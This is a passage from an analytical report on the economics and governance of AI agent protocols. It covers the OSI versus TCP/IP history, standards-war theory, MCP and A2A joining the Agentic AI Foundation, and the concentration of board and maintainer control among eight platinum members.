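An early public mandate might reduce these delays, but governments have backed the wrong standard before. In the 1980s, international standards bodies developed a set of network protocols called OSI as a rival to TCP/IP, the protocols the internet uses today. The European Community, national telephone administrations and vendors such as IBM endorsed OSI. Its committees tried to complete the specifications before anyone had built working versions, and compromises between competing interests made them hard to implement. By the early 1990s, many of those committees were coordinating their work by email that ran over TCP/IP. The US and European mandates for OSI faded, and it largely disappeared.

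The federal rule on HTTPS came much later in the life of its standard. By the 2016 deadline, HTTPS had been a published standard for 16 years, and payment sites had long used it. The rule also applied only to the government's own websites. Agent IDs in late 2026 are closer to OSI's position, with candidate parts but no tested standard for dealings between strangers. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the official Doug Cossa said US government agencies still lack a unified system for identifying AI agents.

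Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, warn of "agentic ossification", in which rules for identity, communication and safety become fixed before anyone understands their long-term effects. They are most concerned about robots, vehicles and medical devices, which may stay in service for decades while AI models change within weeks. They also warn that proprietary systems can become entrenched while standards bodies deliberate. Waiting therefore carries its own risk, since a dominant company's ID scheme could become as hard to replace as a bad public standard.

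In a GovAI analysis, Chan favours light measures for now. He thinks government involvement is clearly necessary only for official IDs, because a business may want its agent to prove who is behind it and only the state can supply the means of checking. Elsewhere he would have agencies monitor security, fair treatment and compatibility, and bring companies together to write standards if problems appear. He also warns that governments may lack the technical skill to build infrastructure themselves, and that users may avoid a public system for fear of surveillance.

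A government could also take a middle course by requiring a result and leaving the format open, which neither Chan nor Bucknall and colleagues propose in this form. For IDs, it could require companies that deploy agents for high-risk tasks to name an accountable person when a court asks. For logs, it could require them to keep certain records for a fixed period. Companies could then change formats as the technology improved, and investigators could use agents to translate the older records. Such a rule would still reduce privacy, since a detailed log is sensitive in any format.

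## Who controls the standards for agents, and why would a company share control?

Anthropic paid to develop MCP, let its rivals use it for free and then handed it to a foundation that those rivals help run. *Information Rules* (1998), a book on business strategy by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, explains how this can be profitable. They describe a firm's reward from a technology as the total value it adds to the industry multiplied by the firm's share of that value. Opening the technology to others tends to raise the total value but lower the firm's share.

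Suppose a company keeps a protocol to itself. The protocol adds $100 million of value, and the company captures 60% of that, or $60 million. If the company instead lets anyone implement the protocol, many more services adopt it and it adds $1 billion. The company captures only 10% of that, but still earns more, $100 million. If the open protocol added only $500 million, the company would earn $50 million and would do better to keep it closed.

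A company that already dominates its market has less to gain from opening its protocol. If its closed protocol adds $900 million in value and the company captures 80%, it earns $720 million. If opening the protocol raises the total to $1 billion, the company must keep at least 72% to earn as much.

The company can earn its share without charging for the protocol. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, which are worth more to customers if they can use more tools.

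### What helps a company win a standards war

Shapiro and Varian's *The Art of Standards Wars* describes a standards war as a battle for market dominance between incompatible technologies, such as VHS and Betamax video recorders. Their book *Information Rules* lists seven assets that help a company win one. The second column below is a rough judgement about agent developers and doesn't come from the book.

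| Asset | Who holds it among agent developers |
|---|---|
| Control over an installed base | OpenAI through ChatGPT; Google and Microsoft through their existing software |
| Intellectual property rights | Of little use for MCP and A2A, which anyone may implement |
| Ability to innovate | All the leading AI companies |
| First-mover advantage | Anthropic, for connecting agents to tools |
| Manufacturing ability | Amazon, Google and Microsoft, if cheap computing capacity counts |
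| Strength in complements (products that people use alongside the technology) | Companies with popular models, cloud services or business software |
| Brand name and reputation | All the large companies |

Anthropic had a head start with MCP but fewer users than OpenAI, Google or Microsoft, which gave it a reason to seek allies. Moving first isn't enough without the other assets. For example, IBM released its Agent Communication Protocol a month before Google released A2A, but IBM's own agent framework, BeeAI, now supports A2A.

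### Why a leader may refuse compatibility

Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society as a whole, while firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when the harm to society outweighs the benefit.

The model can produce a sharp conflict over compatibility. In one example, a firm starts with the whole market, 16 million users who each pay $16. Its rival's product is incompatible, and no one buys it because no one expects others to use it. If the two products become compatible, the firms share a network of 25 million users, and competition cuts the price to $12.50.

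| $ million | Leader alone | Compatible products |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's profit | 256 | 156 |
| Rival's profit | 0 | 156 |
| Users' gain beyond the price they pay | 128 | 313 |
| Total | 384 | 625 |

The numbers leave out production costs and the cost of making the products compatible. They are based on the assumptions that, without a network, the buyer willing to pay the most would pay $10 and each $1 cut in price below that would bring in another million buyers, and that a network of *y* million users adds 5.5√*y* dollars to what each buyer will pay.

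With compatibility, the leader loses $100 million, while its rival and the users together gain $341 million. If compatibility requires a joint standard, the leader can veto it. The rival could buy the leader's consent with any payment between $100 million and $156 million, and both firms would be better off.

The rival could also build an adapter without the leader's permission, unless the leader can stop it. Atari developed a converter that let its customers play Nintendo games, but Nintendo blocked it by asserting its intellectual property in an encryption chip inside each new game. Katz and Shapiro point out that patent and copyright law therefore helps determine whether one firm can achieve compatibility alone or needs every firm to agree.

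Katz and Shapiro also found that a monopolist can earn more after a rival enters. Buyers expect a lone seller to charge high prices, so they expect a small network and won't pay much to join it. The monopolist would like to promise lower prices, but buyers have no reason to believe the promise until there is a competitor.

### Four paths to compatibility

Farrell and Simcoe describe four ways for an industry to become compatible. Firms with rival technologies can fight a standards war until buyers settle on one. The interested parties can negotiate in a committee. A leader, such as a dominant firm, a large customer or a government, can choose a standard that the others follow. Finally, everyone can keep their own systems and connect them with converters, or join several systems at once.

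Committees produce most of the compatibility standards in a typical laptop, though economists have paid more attention to standards wars and leading firms. Farrell and Simcoe cite a study of about 250 of these standards, which found that industry consortia supplied 44%, accredited standards bodies 36% and single companies 20%.

Standards committees are slow when each member has a lot to gain from getting its own design chosen, perhaps because it has patents to license or products ready to sell. Two firms may both prefer a common standard to none, yet each will hold out longer the more it stands to gain. In a 1988 model, Farrell and Saloner compared a committee, where each side waits for the other to give in, with a standards war, where each side tries to capture the market first. The committee reached a common standard more often but took longer. Letting firms launch products while they negotiated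 was faster than a committee alone and less likely than a war to leave the industry split.

The competing standards TCP/IP and OSI came from two different kinds of committee. OSI's national delegations negotiated full specifications before anyone had built them. The IETF, whose unofficial motto is "rough consensus and running code", took over the development of internet protocols in 1986 and expected every proposal to come with a working implementation.

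TCP/IP also had a powerful sponsor, the US Department of Defense. It grew out of ARPANET, a research network that the department paid for. On 1 January 1983, ARPANET switched permanently from its older protocol to TCP/IP. Universities and laboratories were therefore already using TCP/IP while OSI's committees were still negotiating. After the World Wide Web took off in 1993, TCP/IP was practically impossible to displace.

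This history supports the case for testing standards early, but the comparison is imperfect because TCP/IP had a head start as well as a faster committee. OSI's work also produced X.509 certificates, which Bucknall and colleagues note are still fundamental to internet security.

### How MCP and A2A reached a foundation

MCP began as one company's standard, but OpenAI began adopting it across its products in March 2025, four months after MCP's release. By February 2026, Merlin Stein had counted over 70,000 potential MCP servers. Bucknall and colleagues note that the internet took about two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts. This comparison somewhat overstates MCP's growth, since an MCP server is a small program that runs on the network built during those decades.

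A2A followed a similar course. Its stable version 1.0 came out in March 2026. By August, over 150 organisations backed it, according to A2A Protocol, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft had built support for it into their cloud services. The numbers of backers and servers don't measure how often agents use the protocols.

MCP moved to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in December 2025, alongside OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a format for instructing coding agents, and goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. A2A joined them in August 2026. The foundation's membership grew from nearly 150 early in 2026 (SecurityBrief) to 190 in May (TechIntelPro, *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations*, 2026) and 305 by 22 October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The foundation also announced four more projects that day, bringing its total to ten. The new projects are Agent Skills from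 Anthropic, Open Responses from OpenAI, OpenEnv from Hugging Face and OpenSandbox from Alibaba.

Farrell and Simcoe offer one explanation for such gifts. A small firm that builds on another company's platform has to worry that the owner will later raise fees or change the rules to capture the small firm's profits. If it is worried enough, it won't build at all. The owner can reassure it by handing the interface to a standards body, as Xerox did with Ethernet and Microsoft with ActiveX. Alibaba's Xiaobin Xu gave a similar reason for donating OpenSandbox, saying in a statement published by the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) that Alibaba didn't want the project's future "to be defined by a single company".

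This can't be the whole explanation for MCP, because OpenAI adopted it nine months before Anthropic donated it. The freedom to implement it was evidently enough for one of Anthropic's largest rivals. The donation may have mattered more to companies deciding how much to invest in MCP over the long term.

A company can also give away a standard and keep an advantage in the parts around it. Economists disagree about whether Intel did this with USB. In Gawer and Henderson's account, Intel shared USB as a leader doing what was best for the whole system. MacKie-Mason and Netz argue that Intel gained a lead over competitors with USB 2.0 by delaying the release of information about how the standard's controller connected to Intel's own chips.

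The AAIF hasn't ended competition between agent protocols. In *The protocol proliferation problem*, Branscombe (2026) counts at least three protocols abbreviated ACP, along with several newer proposals. One of the newer proposals, Agentic Resource Discovery, has authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face. It concerns how agents discover services, and Branscombe points out that whoever controls discovery can influence which services agents find.

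### Who runs the AAIF

Bucknall and colleagues examined the AAIF's governance as of October 2026. Its rules allow at most eight platinum members, and the same eight companies have held those places since the launch: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board, which controls the budget and reviews new projects, and one to the technical committee. The gold members share one board seat, and silver and associate members have none. The eight platinum members, under 3% of the 305 members, hold eight of the nine board seats and every seat on the technical committee.

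The foundation's own pages match much of this account. The Agentic AI Foundation charges $350,000 for platinum membership, which it limits to eight companies and marks "Not Available". Gold membership costs $200,000 and includes the right to stand for the shared seat. Associate membership is free for approved non-profit, academic and government bodies, but they get no vote. NIST joined as an associate in the quarter to October. David Nalley of AWS chairs the board, according to the foundation's *Governing Board* page. The foundation also lists one technical committee member from each platinum company. Anthropic's member chairs the committee, and Microsoft's is co-chair.

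Bucknall and colleagues also cite a charter rule that, during a three-year "startup period", lets platinum members that have contributed projects veto changes to the charter, new policies, a higher platinum cap and additional projects. They read this as giving Anthropic, Block and OpenAI a veto each.

MCP kept its own leadership when it moved to the foundation. Two lead maintainers hold ultimate authority for life, and only they can propose changes to the project's governance. Below them, six core maintainers make the final technical decisions. All of these maintainers currently work for the eight platinum companies. One of the lead maintainers also chairs the AAIF's technical committee.

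Two other foundations under the Linux Foundation spread power more widely. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers, and the PyTorch Foundation hosts a widely used library for building AI models.

| | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum board seats | One per member, at most eight members | One per member, no cap | One per member, no cap |
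| Gold board seats | One in total | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Silver board seats | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Leadership of the main project | MCP: two lead maintainers for life | Kubernetes: seven people, whom contributors elect for two years | PyTorch: a lead maintainer, whom a large majority of core maintainers can remove |

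The 33 silver members that joined the AAIF in the quarter to October would have been enough for three board seats under either of the other foundations' rules. Unlike the AAIF, the CNCF also names neutrality as a core value in its charter and reserves a separate technical board for organisations that use its software but don't sell it.

The IETF has no members, and anyone can take part. Each year it draws ten people at random from its active contributors, and they appoint most of its leaders, usually for two-year terms. Twenty eligible contributors can petition for a recall committee, which can remove a leader by a three-quarters vote. The AAIF and MCP give contributors no such power.

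### What defenders of this arrangement can say

Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's leaders could steer the protocol towards their employers' products or block features that would help a competitor, and that the wider community could not remove those leaders. The paper does not allege that anyone has abused these powers.

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) gives its other members some influence. It says they can propose and chair working groups and nominate people for committees. Anyone can watch the technical committee's meetings. Two of the first seven working groups, on "identity and trust" and "observability and traceability", cover topics close to the agent IDs and logs that still lack a common standard. But the AAIF reported in February that platinum members chaired every group.

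The eight companies also compete with one another, which should make it harder for any one of them to use the foundation for its own benefit. Their rivalry protects outsiders less when all eight want the same thing.

Concentrated control may also keep a fast-changing protocol coherent. Farrell and Simcoe list speed as a leader's main advantage and add that a leader can break deadlocks. In one of their models, a neutral outsider who ends a committee's deadlock often improves the result, even if that outsider knows little about the technology. MCP's maintainers, by contrast, know the technology well but work for companies with a stake in it.

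A small group might put security first more easily than a large one, as Bucknall and colleagues accept, but it can also decide against a security measure. In April 2026, the company OX Security reported that MCP's official software passes certain launch commands to the operating system without checking them. An attacker who can change an application's settings could use this to run any program. One proposed fix would have let applications launch only verified servers. Anthropic answered that application developers are responsible for protecting the settings, which MCP treats as trusted. The fix would also have stopped every existing server launched this way from starting until its author updated it. Anthropic's choice may have been reasonable, but users who disagreed had no formal way to challenge it.

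Control may loosen once MCP changes less quickly. But the veto is the only part of the arrangement with an end date, and MCP's two lead maintainers would have to propose any change to their own powers.

The IETF is also an imperfect model. Companies pay employees to work on its standards full-time, and critics say this lets large firms capture the process. Between 2010 and 2019, the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32% to 42% of the draft standards. Other critics say the IETF's confrontational culture drives away non-profit groups. Open participation hasn't produced equal influence, but IETF contributors can at least remove their leaders.

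### Could dissenters start their own version?

MCP's code is free to copy, so contributors who dislike its leadership can develop their own version, called a "fork". Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a fork could compete, because many companies already use MCP and many possible backers already support it through the AAIF. They add that people who never contribute code also have an interest in how critical infrastructure is run.

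The economics of an installed base mostly supports their doubts, but an exact copy of MCP would work with every existing server, so its first users would lose nothing. They would lose connections only when the fork changed something that MCP kept, so a fork over a fundamental disagreement would lose them more connections than a fork over a small one.

If MCP has the 70,000 servers in Stein's count and a fully incompatible fork makes each connection worth 25% more, a developer who can support only one version should stay with MCP until the fork has 56,000 servers. Anyone who switches earlier is worse off until the fork reaches that size, which is how excess inertia arises. Developers could support both versions or have agents translate between them, but they would then have two systems to maintain.

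If OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all backed a fork, most tool makers would have good reason to follow. A small maker of restaurant software could copy the code just as freely, but it would have trouble persuading anyone to adopt its version. The three large companies already have seats on the board and the technical committee, so the threat of a fork mainly protects the eight platinum members from one another.
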